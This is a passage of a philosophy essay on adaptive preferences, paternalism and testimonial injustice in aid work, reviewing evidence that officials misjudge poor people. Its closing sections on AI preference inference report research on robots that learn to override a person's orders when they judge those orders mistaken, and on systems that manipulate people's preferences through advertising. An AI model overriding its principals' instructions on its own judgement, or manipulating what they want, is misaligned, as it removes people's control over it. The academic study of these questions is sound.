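Khader may still need some idea of autonomy. On her definition, a preference that a person would keep in better conditions is not adaptive. But if only flourishing mattered, a preference that damages someone's health would be as worrying after she had turned down the alternatives as before. The obvious reason to treat it differently afterwards is that she has now chosen it for herself, which is a reason based on autonomy. Philosophers have therefore considered theories on which a preference is adaptive only if it is incompatible with basic flourishing and the person lacked alternatives she could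 recognise and seriously consider.

Such a theory needs a standard for judging the alternatives. If they must be objectively good, outsiders can question more preferences and will catch more deprivation. If the person herself need only have found them worth considering, outsiders will have to leave more people alone. For example, a severely depressed man might decide against treatment after weighing several alternatives that he takes seriously but that nobody else would think worth having. Others could question his decision as adaptive only under the objective standard.

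The second version shows more respect for people's judgement, but it has an awkward result in the camp. A mother who has thought hard about whether to sell the flour or the blankets has taken both alternatives seriously, so on this version her preference for selling flour is her own and nobody should question it. That may be right. The agency can still give her more food and blankets because the family lacks them, and if it keeps this in mind, the second version does the family no harm. The danger is that officials may treat "it was her own choice" as a reason to do nothing.

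### Who decides which preferences to question

That danger supports a worry Ward takes from Dotson about the power of anyone who judges other people's knowledge or agency. Dotson proposes studying the conditions in which people produce knowledge instead of judging who has it. Ward doubts that theories of agency can avoid the problem so easily, since describing the conditions that support agency implies something about who has it.

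Being judged to lack agency is insulting, and Ward points out that it can also exclude people from contracts and labour bargaining, and that institutions may give their interests less weight. But crediting people with too much agency can also harm them. Governments exaggerate the agency of migrants and refugees to justify keeping them out. Similarly, a donor who hears that a family "freely chose" to sell its flour may decide the ration is too generous. An aid agency that refuses to question anybody's preferences may therefore help the donor cut the ration.

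Ward adds that philosophers tend to model full agency on people whose surroundings make it easy for them to act. If the officer swapped her own meal allowance for food she liked better, her colleagues would think her practical and wouldn't ask her to explain, even though she would be making the same kind of exchange as the family that bought sorghum.

Khader's procedure does not remove this imbalance, because the officer chooses whose preferences to investigate. Refugees cannot call a meeting to discuss whether the agency's preference for wheat is distorted. Khader says that research on how luxury distorts the preferences of the powerful would help, but her procedure gives refugees no way to start such an inquiry.

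The officer also decides when deliberation ends. Suppose a woman sees nothing wrong with her preference, but at each meeting there is a 20 per cent chance that she will agree with the officer out of politeness. If the officer holds up to five meetings and stops as soon as the woman agrees, the chance of a false agreement rises to 67 per cent, assuming the meetings are independent. The officer may be patient and kind throughout, and may sincerely report that they reached agreement after a long conversation. The officer would avoid this problem by fixing the number of meetings in advance and recording every answer.

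Khader's texts suggest a reply to Ward. Khader described the "agency dilemma", the difficulty of representing deprived people as agents without hiding what others have done to them, and her definition is partly an attempt to escape it. Under this definition, the officer judges a preference and the conditions around it, and makes no claim about how much agency or autonomy the mother has. According to Ward, Khader goes further in her more recent work, saying that feminists should ask what agency "brings about in the world" as well as whether people have it. In *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and “Other” Women’s Power*, Khader criticises Western feminists for comparing other cultures with an idealised West instead of asking which forms of power would advance gender justice in actual conditions. A review of her later book, also in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a similar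 contrast between improving justice and demanding that women achieve all of it at once, whatever they lose in the attempt.

This answers the complaint about ascribing agency fairly well. The officer still decides who is failing to flourish, but that power is less dangerous, because others can check some of her judgements with a weighing scale or a list of market prices, and because someone who is failing to flourish can still be the best judge of her own reasons. Khader's requirement that people take part in the diagnosis gives the mother a say once the inquiry has begun, but not in whether to begin it, and it gives her no one to appeal to if she thinks the officer has misunderstood her. Ward wants theorists to be answerable to the communities they describe, and he warns that recruiting theorists from oppressed groups cannot by itself correct a structural imbalance. An agency that hired refugees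 as nutrition officers would probably get better answers, but its officers would still choose which households to visit.

### When deliberation ends in disagreement

Deliberation may also end in disagreement. Khader's answers to the charges of paternalism and disrespect depend on people wanting to flourish, since the officer can then present herself as helping them get what they already want. Khader admits that some people do not, and that these are the difficult cases for her theory. Her later definition implies that if someone keeps a harmful preference when better conditions are available, outsiders should stop calling it adaptive, though they may still think it is bad for that person.

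The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that Khader could focus instead on how such preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression. If a woman goes hungry because she thinks wives should, her neighbours may find it harder to refuse to do the same. If the officer tells her this, the woman has a different reason to change, which she can accept or reject without anyone doubting what she says about herself. But this asks a lot of the hungriest person in the household, and the officer would do better to begin with the husbands.

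## Evidence on how outsiders misjudge poor people's views and choices

Critics of adaptive preference think that outsiders who deliberate with refugees or villagers usually start with an unflattering idea of them. Researchers have tested parts of that claim by comparing officials' guesses about poor people with poor people's own answers, letting volunteers restrict strangers' choices, and changing one detail in the description of a person to see whether readers judged him differently. They found many errors, some of which depend on whether the person being judged is poor. Under Fricker's definition, such errors are prejudice only if outsiders hold on to them against the evidence, which none of these studies tests directly.

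### What aid officials expect poor people to say

For the World Bank's *World Development Report 2015*, researchers asked the Bank's staff to predict how poor people in Jakarta, Nairobi and Lima would respond to several statements, and put the same statements to residents. They defined poor people as the poorest third of each city by wealth. They invited 4,797 staff, of whom 1,850 took part, about half in Washington and half in country offices. Forty-two per cent of the staff who took part predicted that most poor people in Nairobi would agree that "vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilization", but only 11 per cent of the poor people sampled there agreed.

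The 42 per cent is the share of staff who expected a majority of poor people to agree, so the 31-point gap between the two percentages is not the size of anyone's error. Those staff were badly wrong, but the other 58 per cent did not make that mistake. In IGC's *Focusing behavioural economics on development professionals*, the economist Timothy Taylor treats the staff figure as an estimate of how many poor people would agree, which makes the typical staff member look worse on this question than they were.

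The typical official did do badly on other questions. Reading the Bank's charts, Taylor estimates that staff predicted about 20 per cent of the poorest third would agree with "What happens to me in the future mostly depends on me", and that about 80 per cent did. If the Bank scored this question as it scored the one on vaccines, about four in five staff failed to predict the most common answer. For "I feel helpless in dealing with the problems of life", Philanthropy Daily reads the staff's prediction as about half, and actual agreement as about 30 per cent of the poor in Lima and under 10 per cent in Jakarta. About half did agree in Nairobi, and the World Bank itself claims an overestimate of helplessness only for Jakarta and Lima.

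The UK's aid ministry at the time, the Department for International Development (DFID), ran a parallel survey in 2015, with answers from 1,147 staff and a response rate of 73 per cent, against 39 per cent at the Bank. Dercon (2016), in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, gives the results for two statements:

| Statement | Staff who expected "agree" or "true" to be the poor's commonest answer | Poor people who gave that answer | Staff who expected it of the non-poor | Non-poor people who gave it |
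|---|---|---|---|---|
| My future mostly depends on me | 25% | 85% | 77% | 83% |
| Vaccines can cause sterilisation | 39% | 23% | 15% | 19% |

On control over the future, poor and better-off people gave almost the same answers. Three-quarters of DFID's staff were right about the better-off, but three-quarters were wrong about the poor. If the staff had just known little about the places, they should have been about as wrong about both groups. They seem to have assumed that other people are like themselves unless those people are poor (71 per cent agreed with the statement when answering for themselves). This ties the error to identity, and it matches the picture of the passive poor that Narayan and Fricker describe.

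Contact with poor countries did not seem to help. The World Bank found no significant difference between staff in country offices and staff at headquarters, or between those who worked directly on poverty and those who did not. Jaggar's point about distance suggests there should be some difference. But the country offices were spread across the world, so most of their staff presumably did not live in Jakarta, Nairobi or Lima. An official can also move to a poor country and still meet very few poor people because, as the Bank observes, policy makers tend to live in different places from the poor and use different hospitals and schools.

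### Whether the residents' answers deserve trust

Aid Thoughts' *You just don't get me*, a post on a development economics blog, offers another reading of the question about control. How someone's life turns out depends partly on what she does and partly on everything else, including her country's institutions and luck. Where there is no safety net and economic shocks are frequent, these other factors may matter far more than what she does. Poor people who say their future depends mostly on them may then be too optimistic, and the staff may have been realistic about how little control poor people have. Readers of the blog added that respondents might have said what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear, or what might bring more aid.

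This objection is a good reason not to treat the residents' answers as the truth about their lives. It is a weaker excuse for the staff, because the researchers had asked them what poor people would say. Staff who believed that poor people exaggerate their control, or flatter interviewers, should have predicted that they would agree. The residents' answers about vaccines have some outside support, since the World Bank puts Kenya's immunisation coverage at over 80 per cent. Parents can vaccinate a child and still worry, but a population that widely believed vaccines caused sterility would probably not vaccinate at that rate.

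Sen expected deprived people to make light of their troubles, while the staff expected them to say they were helpless. A defender of Sen could therefore treat the confidence residents expressed in the survey as further evidence of adaptation, but would have to explain why the middle and top thirds of each city gave much the same answers as the poorest third.

Another possibility is that some of the staff made accurate predictions about the wrong population. The poorest third of a capital city may be considerably better off than the landless labourer an official pictures when someone says "poor people". The surveys cannot rule this out, but an official who always takes "poor" to mean destitute will still misjudge many of the people his programmes serve.

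The Bank's researchers compared choices as well as opinions. They asked staff whether they would drive for 45 minutes to save $50 on a watch. The more expensive the watch, the fewer said yes, although the saving and the drive stayed the same. When they asked people in Nairobi a similar question about a phone, the price made no difference in any income group. An official may think a labourer who crosses the city to save a little on something expensive is confused about the value of his time, even though it is the official who values an hour differently depending on the price.

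Officials also make errors that have nothing to do with anyone's poverty. When the Bank's researchers described a response to an epidemic in terms of lives saved, 75 per cent of staff chose the option with a certain outcome, but only 34 per cent did when the researchers described the same outcome as lives lost. At DFID, 65 per cent of staff interpreted a table of figures correctly when its labels concerned a skin cream, but fewer than half did when the labels concerned the minimum wage. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri attribute this sort of mistake to ideology. A wrong guess about Nairobi may come from the same habit of interpreting new questions through existing beliefs, without contempt for anyone. The habit does not explain why those beliefs portray poor people as helpless and everyone else as in control.

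### Restricting strangers' choices

Some people will override a stranger's choice when they know nothing about the stranger's class or background. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, asked laboratory participants to decide which of three options, at least one, to leave available to a later participant. Each option paid one sum that day and another six months later, and options that paid more that day paid less in total. Participants could also leave all three and write the other person advice, so they didn't have to remove an option to express an opinion.

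In one example, where the most patient option paid nothing on the day and 15 euros later, 15 per cent of participants removed an alternative that paid 2 euros on the day and 9 later, and 31 per cent removed one that paid 4 on the day and 2 later. Those who removed options mostly believed this was good for the other person. They imposed slightly more patience when the researchers delayed all the payments, so temptation by immediate cash was not their main concern. Patient people imposed more patience than impatient people did. Both groups wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they would themselves, so both expected their restrictions to change what others chose about equally often. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the interventions were misguided even by the interveners' own aims.

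The participants did respond to what people said about themselves, imposing considerably more patience on those who called themselves impatient and unhappy about it than on those who said they were content to be impatient. An official who gave even that much weight to a poor woman's contentment would do better than one who recorded it as "lowered expectations".

Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, studied people who override a preference they already know. One participant had to choose between a safe sum and a lottery whose odds he might not fully know. Another could leave the choice to him or impose an option. When the chooser knew the odds, interventions fell by more than 60 per cent. This is encouraging because it means most people intervene because they think the other person is ignorant, and stop when he is not.

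In a second experiment, Grossmann told some of the interveners which option the chooser preferred. Those who intervened gave this information about as much weight as their own preference. When both people preferred the safe sum, the intervener imposed it in 79.6 per cent of cases. When both preferred the lottery, the intervener imposed it in only 52.2 per cent of cases, and otherwise forced the chooser to take a safe sum that neither of them wanted. Grossmann suggests that some options seem right to impose regardless of anyone's preferences, perhaps because nobody will regret them. A similar instinct could explain why an aid agency hands out flour when its staff and the refugees would all rather have cash.

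The researcher had told these interveners what the chooser wanted, and they overrode his preference anyway. This is paternalism without a credibility deficit, because they did not disbelieve anyone. So when an aid worker refuses what a woman asks for, the refusal does not by itself show that he doubted her word, let alone that he doubted it because she is poor, since he might have done the same to a colleague.

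### Doubts about whether people can use help well

Aid agencies do not treat everyone as they treat colleagues. *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself* (Schroeder, Waytz and Epley, 2017) reports nine experiments on paternalistic aid, which restricts the recipient's choices, for example by providing food parcels instead of cash. Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping* gives the example of a homeless person and a friend who each ask you for a few dollars to buy lunch. You can give cash or part of your sandwich, and you may well give the friend the cash.

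The first experiment used two real charities, GiveDirectly, which gives poor people money, and the Red Cross, which mostly gives goods. Schroeder and colleagues expected donors with a low opinion of recipients' mental capacities to favour the Red Cross. In this experiment and the next, participants judged restrictive aid, such as goods instead of money, more effective for people who seemed less mentally capable. In a third experiment, participants gave more restrictively to recipients who were described as relatively incompetent.

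People apply the same reasoning to nearly everyone except themselves. Most participants in the experiments thought that restrictive policies would work better on other adults than on them, and Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to a general belief that one's own mind is more capable than other people's. Participants asked the day after Thanksgiving, when many Americans have just overeaten, expected policies against obesity to work better on themselves than participants asked the day before did. Given that result, the general tendency looks like vanity, which would affect how people judge a banker's diet as much as a labourer's.

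The last of the nine experiments matters most to the critics' case. Participants judged a person less mentally capable when told that the person received restrictive aid rather than freer aid. Nearly all countries give most of their aid in goods or services, according to research that Schroeder and colleagues cite. If the result holds in real programmes, neighbours, donors and caseworkers would judge a family less capable because it received a food parcel, whatever the reason for choosing food. When the mother in that family later explains why she sold some of the food, she may start with less credibility than if the agency had given her money.

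The experiments show that beliefs about a person's mind affect what others give them, but not that donors underrate poor people because they are poor. In the third experiment, the researchers supplied the information about competence, so participants who acted on it were not showing prejudice. The law did once endorse unfair beliefs about the minds of other groups. Schroeder and colleagues quote an American ruling of 1868 that approved paternalism towards "idiots, minors, or married women".

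### The belief that poverty toughens people

In *The thick skin bias in judgments about people in poverty* (2020), the psychologists Cheek and Shafir report that people expect hardship to hurt the poor less. They varied whether the person being judged was poor, using short descriptions reproduced in NYSSCPA's *Series of Princeton U Studies Find 'Thick Skin Bias'* (2020). Some participants read about Jordan, whose family often struggles to pay for food and rent, while others read about a Jordan who had never had financial difficulties. Everyone then judged how much various events would upset him, such as a friend's partner being rude to him, a speeding car nearly hitting him, or people ignoring him at a council meeting.

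In a nationally representative sample of 771 Americans, reported in slides published by IFS (2020), participants thought the events would distress the poorer person less, by about half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the poor version would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 63 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The gap does not seem to come from an assumption that poor people are more used to such events, such as noise at night. It was at least as large for events that people considered equally likely to happen to rich and poor (0.49 standard deviations) as for events they considered less likely to happen to the rich (0.39).

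Cheek and Shafir distinguish the bias from a tendency to dehumanise the poor. Their 18 studies included professionals as well as members of the public. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, people who worked in social work, education and hospitality showed the bias too, and it persisted when the researchers changed Jordan's race or gender. Participants thought that poverty had "toughened" even five-year-olds. People of low status made the same judgement about others like them, though not about themselves, so an agency that hires staff from poor neighbourhoods may find that they share the bias.

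Experiments about imaginary people like Jordan cannot show on their own that these judgements are false. Cheek and Shafir argue that people make them even when they are plainly false. The strongest evidence concerns violence against women. Poorer women suffer sexual harassment and domestic violence more often and more severely. *People believe sexual harassment and domestic violence are less harmful for women in poverty* reports four studies with 3,052 participants, who thought this violence harmed poorer women less. This belief led them to neglect poorer victims.

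Officials in the World Bank's survey thought poor people felt more helpless than they did, while participants in the other study thought poor people felt less hurt than others. Someone who pictured the poor as numb and resigned could hold both beliefs. Still, a critic who cites both studies should say which mistake a given outsider is making, because they lead to different treatment. A caseworker who expects a poor woman to be helpless may take over decisions she could make, while one who expects her to feel little hurt may do nothing for her.

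The second caseworker's view resembles Sen's idea that people get used to deprivation. But Sen did not think this made deprivation less harmful, whereas participants in these studies took toughness as a reason to think less harm had occurred.

### What recipients say when someone asks

Officials can ask people what they value instead of guessing. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight surveyed nearly 2,000 people in poor communities in Ghana and Kenya for GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities. GiveWell has to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that raise incomes, and had until then relied largely on its staff's judgements of how much each was worth. The people surveyed put more weight on saving lives, especially those of young children, than GiveWell had. Some would not trade a life for any amount of cash. The following year GiveWell revised its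 values to count these answers alongside the views of donors and its staff.

Recipients' answers changed how an outside body spends money, although they did not settle the matter. Questions about trading lives for cash are hard for both recipients and donors to answer, and either group may give the reply that sounds most decent. If GiveWell gives recipients' answers less weight than donors', it needs a reason specific to the recipients' answers, or it should say openly that it weighs them less because the money belongs to the donors.

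Aid recipients sometimes reject what opponents of paternalism expect them to want. The economists Kalle Hirvonen and John Hoddinott studied Ethiopia's large public safety-net programme, which pays poor households in cash or food. Most households said they preferred to receive at least part of their payment as food, though the programme mostly paid in cash. Their preference for food rose with food prices, and households near markets were keener on cash. These answers seem considered, since food keeps its value to a family when prices rise, while a fixed sum of money buys less. An official who had read Schroeder's experiments and switched every household to cash out of respect would have overridden most households' stated preference, as would an official who refused them cash on the assumption that they would drink it.

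Ground Truth Solutions, which surveys people who receive aid in emergencies, asks whether they think aid providers take their opinions into account, and in many crises large numbers have said no. It called its 2022 global report *Listening Is Not Enough* because people who had given their views had seen too little change. Someone who feels unheard may have met an official who thought her word worthless, an official who believed her but had no budget, or no official at all. She is the best witness to how the agency treated her, but her answer is weak evidence of why, because she could not observe the reasons.

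### When a wrong belief becomes a prejudice

The DFID survey comes closest to showing what Fricker's theory requires, because DFID staff misjudged the poor on a question where they judged better-off people correctly. But no poor person told the staff that she was in control of her future, so the survey didn't test whether they would believe her. The experiments on Jordan have the same gap, because participants only read about him and never heard him complain. A doctor who thinks that poverty toughens people may give less credit to a poor patient who says she is in pain, or may not ask her, but the experiments didn't test either possibility.

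It is also unclear whether these outsiders had seen any evidence against their beliefs. World Bank staff could have looked up Kenya's vaccination rate. DFID's staff made similar mistakes in 2015, when the Bank's findings were already public (they were out by December 2014), but there is no evidence that DFID's staff had read them. The Bank also did not hide its own errors. A member of the report's team admitted on the World Bank blog that the Bank's ideas about how poor people think were "sometimes inaccurate". This openness counts slightly against prejudice in the institution, though its staff may not have changed their minds.

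An agency could gather the missing evidence by testing whether its caseworkers believe a villager less than a teacher. It could give them all the same woman's reason for refusing a job, telling half that she is a villager and half that she is a teacher. It could then show them whether ten villagers' explanations turned out to be true. For instance, one woman might have said she had no childcare, then taken the job when a nursery opened.

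Suppose a caseworker thinks villagers give their true reasons half the time, while his colleague thinks they do nine times in ten. If ten villagers' explanations all prove true, that result is about 357 times as probable on the colleague's view as on the caseworker's. Even if the caseworker initially thought his own view 20 times as likely as his colleague's, he should now think hers about 18 times as likely as his. If he still doubts the eleventh villager's explanation as much as he doubted the first, without any particular reason to doubt her, he is prejudiced in Fricker's sense and is doing her a testimonial injustice.

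## How AI systems infer what people want and when they discount what people say

Computer systems that estimate what people want need some level of trust in those people, and the designer often sets it in advance as a single number. A caseworker who doubts villagers, by contrast, can change his mind after ten of their explanations prove true.

Preference inference estimates what a person wants from a record of what she did, and sometimes of what she said. The designers assume a model of how people's wants produce their choices, and the system finds the wants that would make her recorded choices most probable under that model. One common version is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a program to act so as to earn a numerical reward, while the inverse version has the program observe someone acting and estimate what reward she is trying to earn.

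A recommender system, which chooses what a video or shopping site shows people next, can infer what they want from what they do. If a viewer finishes every cookery programme and abandons the news, the simplest model, that people watch what they want to watch, implies that she wants cookery. A designer who assumes that tired people watch things they later regret could interpret the same record differently and recommend more news. Developers of chat assistants use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the developers fit a model that scores answers consistently with those comparisons, and they then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. The developers must also assume something about how reliably people pick the answer they prefer.

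### A number for how reliable people are

The usual assumption is that people choose well but noisily. In the version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use to unify many kinds of evidence, the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to that power:

P(option) = exp(β × value of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

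When the rationality parameter β is zero, a person picks at random, and as β grows, she picks the best option more reliably.

Suppose option A is one unit better for her than option B. At β = 2 she is exp(2), or 7.4, times as likely to choose A as B, so she chooses A 88 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1 she is only 1.1 times as likely to choose A, and does so 52.5 per cent of the time. Now suppose the system knows that one option is better for her by one unit, but not which one, and it observes her choosing A. At β = 2 that choice has a probability of 0.88 if A is better and 0.12 if B is, a likelihood ratio of 7.4. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 1.1, so her choice gives the system almost no evidence about which option is better.

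Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to speech. They treat a sentence as a choice among the things a person might have said, and link each sentence to the actions that would fit it. If someone tells a robot not to go over the water, the sentence stands for all the routes that avoid the water. Pushing the robot's arm aside or switching the robot off also counts as a choice. A woman's statement that she wants to stay at home is then the same kind of evidence as her staying at home. In Craig's terms, the system treats her as a source of information even when she is trying to be an informant. This is not yet an injustice, since Fricker also asks hearers to match their trust to the evidence. Whether the woman gets the credibility she deserves depends on where β comes from.

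How much a statement changes the system's estimate also depends on what the system assumed beforehand. In an invented case, it has learned from other users that nine in ten prefer a paid job to staying at home, and a woman says she would rather stay. If β, the reliability the system assigns to her statements, is 2, her statement raises the probability that she prefers home from 10 per cent to 45, and repeating it raises that to 86. If β is 0.1, her first statement raises it only to 11 per cent. She would have to say it 22 times, with the system counting each time as fresh evidence, before it became more likely than not that she prefers home. A low β has much the same effect as an outsider's assumption that deprived women call themselves content whatever they feel. The outsider assumes the women's errors run in one direction, while β represents them as random, but her word counts for little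 in both cases.

A low β, which treats a person's choices as a less reliable guide to what she wants, is sometimes correct. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is particularly harmful to the estimate of her preferences, and that estimating β from her own behaviour helps, even when many of her errors are systematic. Designers therefore have a sound technical reason not to trust people too much.

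β is hard to estimate, though, because choices between two options reveal only β multiplied by the difference in value. Someone who picks A 52.5 per cent of the time may be unreliable (β = 0.1) about a difference of one unit, or reliable (β = 2) about a difference of a twentieth of a unit. A woman who keeps changing her mind between two jobs may be a poor judge of jobs, or she may have judged correctly that the two are about equally good. To find out which, a designer has to fix the scale of the woman's values by some other means.

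### The same behaviour with different wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general version of this difficulty. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Even if a system had complete information about what she would do in every possible situation, it could not work out what she wants.

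Say that a woman turns down every job she is offered. Three readings fit her behaviour perfectly:

- She is rational and wants to turn down jobs.
- She is anti-rational and wants to accept jobs, but always does the opposite of what would satisfy her.
- She is indifferent and wants nothing in particular, and turning down jobs is just what she does.

Many other explanations also fit, because for any set of wants, some planner would turn them into the observed behaviour. More observation will not help, since the system already knows everything she would do. Asking her does not help by itself either, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and a thoroughly anti-rational person would give the wrong answer.

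Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that this measure favours the wrong explanations. A program that already reproduces the woman's behaviour needs only a short addition to represent her as wanting whatever she does. A sensible account, on which she wants security and some independence but overestimates certain risks, needs a much longer program because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it operates. Reversing both her wants and her planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the sensible account and the reversed account are about equally simple.

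Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he held it. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. A friend could probably tell which by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the friend would be relying on many assumptions about people that humans already share. They call these normative assumptions and argue that any system that infers what people want needs some of them.

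Some readings of the woman's behaviour are still better than others, despite this result. Nobody seriously thinks that she longs for work and always acts against that desire. But the data alone cannot rule that reading out, so a designer who claims to have found users' "true interests" has always assumed something about what counts as a mistake. Khader's refusal to infer people's reasons from their behaviour rests on a similar idea.

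Armstrong and Mindermann argue that having the user supply the assumption is not a simple solution, because people's views of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions. The same passage gives equally good reasons to distrust the designer. It cites a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and concludes that any division of behaviour into wants and errors carries information about the culture and personality of whoever made it. If the judgements of both users and designers vary, the variation is no reason to prefer the designer's.

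Later researchers have looked for assumptions that designers can defend. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people behave on tasks where the reward is known, then using that to interpret their behavior on tasks where it is unknown. The method replaces a guess about human error with evidence. It still assumes that people err in the same way on both kinds of task, so that someone who is careless in a game played for points would be just as careless in choosing a husband.

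An estimate of a person's preferences can fit her past behaviour and still be wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trivial estimate of a person's rewards, the logarithm of the probability of each of her actions, which fits her behaviour perfectly but differs from her true rewards. Two estimates that fit equally well can also predict different behaviour once her circumstances change, so past behaviour alone may not show what a deprived person would choose if she had better options. Experiments that change people's circumstances may show which estimate is right in some cases.

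Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied when such experiments work. In an example adapted from their model, a woman can go to either of two clinics. The first helps her on 80 per cent of visits and the second on 60 per cent, but she notices only half of the improvements, so the clinics seem to her to succeed 40 and 30 per cent of the time. Another woman notices every improvement, but the clinics in her district really do succeed only 40 and 30 per cent of the time. If the two women start with the same expectations and decide in the same way, the pattern of their choices will be identical however long anyone watches. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which woman is missing improvements.

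The observer can learn more by interfering, at least with confirmation bias, in which a person discounts bad results from an option she already trusts. If the observer makes a trusted option fail many times in a row, someone without the bias will give up on it, while someone with the bias will keep choosing it. This test cannot tell the two clinic patients apart, since both recognise a failed visit as a failure.

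In this model the observer never asks the user how things went. One reason Biechy and colleagues give is that her reports might lead a language model to echo her beliefs back to her. Leaving her account out from the start resembles pre-emptive testimonial injustice, although the reason is a weakness in the language model rather than prejudice about her. It also loses useful information, since a clinic that kept records could ask the first woman how often her visits had helped and see at once that her answer was too low.

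### When a machine should disobey

People sometimes give orders that work against what they want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

In one model, a person orders a robot to do something, and the robot either does it or does something else. They have the same goal, but only the person knows how much each feature of the outcome matters to her. Her orders follow a noisy-choice formula, so some are mistakes. A robot that always obeys carries out these mistakes, but one that estimates her preferences from all her orders so far can recognise an order that is out of line with the rest.

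Milli and colleagues studied robots that infer a person's preferences from her orders. They proved that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. The less reliable she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by overriding her, though this takes longer because it learns less from unreliable orders. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

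The guarantee fails if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. For example, a job service might score offers by a weighted sum of pay and travel time. The first job pays 12 an hour and is 10 minutes away, the second pays 10 and is 20 minutes away, and the third pays 8 and is 30 minutes away. A woman asks for the second. Whatever the weights, the second job's score lies exactly halfway between the other two, so it can never be the highest. Milli and colleagues show that a robot of this kind will never carry out such an order. She may have heard that the foreman at the first workplace molests women, but the service has no feature for foremen, so it will send her to work for him even if she repeats her request. A survey form without a box for the foreman would at least record her answer under "other".

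In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed too much but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

The robot may also be wrong about how reliable the person is. This does not matter if it relies only on her orders and picks the preferences that make them most probable, because the error scales all its estimates by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. But if the robot combines her orders with prior expectations, those expectations get more weight the less reliable it takes her to be. In the case of the woman who prefers home, a system with no prior expectations would have sided with her even at β = 0.1, by 52.5 per cent to 47.5. The system sided against her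 because it combined a low β with a strong expectation about people in general. Similarly, an outsider who gives a villager's word little weight but has no theory about villagers still has no better evidence than what she tells him.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is inadequate. It obeys the first ten orders, say, and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would lead it to carry out that order. If they often would not, the model probably lacks something the person cares about, and the robot should keep obeying. A robot with this rule did better than one without it when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were. The rule treats a person's apparently senseless choices as evidence that the robot misunderstands her, which is roughly what Agarwal asked of economists. Milli and colleagues concluded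 that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

Their robot could override an order but could not change what the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann considered systems that can, and warned that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. They thought a milder version was already possible, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they like the products. Armstrong and Mindermann propose to say that a system overrides someone's wants when it puts her in a situation where she acts badly by the standard of those wants. Applying this test requires knowing what she wanted in the first place. They also admit that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination.

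### Discounting answers that look biased

People click the wrong button, answer in a hurry and say what sounds respectable, which is reason enough for an AI system to infer what they want instead of relying only on what they say. In one field experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, took unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, whatever time the snack was due to arrive. A system that took those choices at face value would treat the effect of the time of day as part of people's tastes.

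Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to correct for such errors by giving each judgement its own β. A language model estimates the probability that a person's chosen answer reflects a known bias, and the higher the probability, the lower the β. With settings chosen here for illustration, an answer with a 10 per cent chance of bias gets a β of 0.98 and one with a 90 per cent chance gets 0.02. For options one unit apart, the first answer has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and the second 1.02, so the second is treated as almost no evidence of what the person wants.

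They tested this on questions written to provoke reasoning errors. A famous one describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Most people choose the second, which cannot be more probable. Horter and colleagues labelled the training data so that the biased answer was preferred to the correct one three times out of four. On the larger of their two sets of questions, a model trained with variable β answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training. Models trained on the same data with a fixed β were right less than 2 per cent of the time.

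That is strong evidence that discounting can work when the judge can detect the error. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected more than 85 per cent of the time, but hardly changed for the four that it detected less than 55 per cent of the time.

But the people in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers could mark answers to its questions as better or worse. Anyone who says Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller is wrong, so a judge does no harm by discounting that answer because of its content. Answers to questions about how to live can't be marked this way. A judge that treated contentment with little as a sign of bias would discount every woman who expressed it, and her testimony could not correct the judge, just as it could not correct an outsider whose diagnosis explains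 away every objection.

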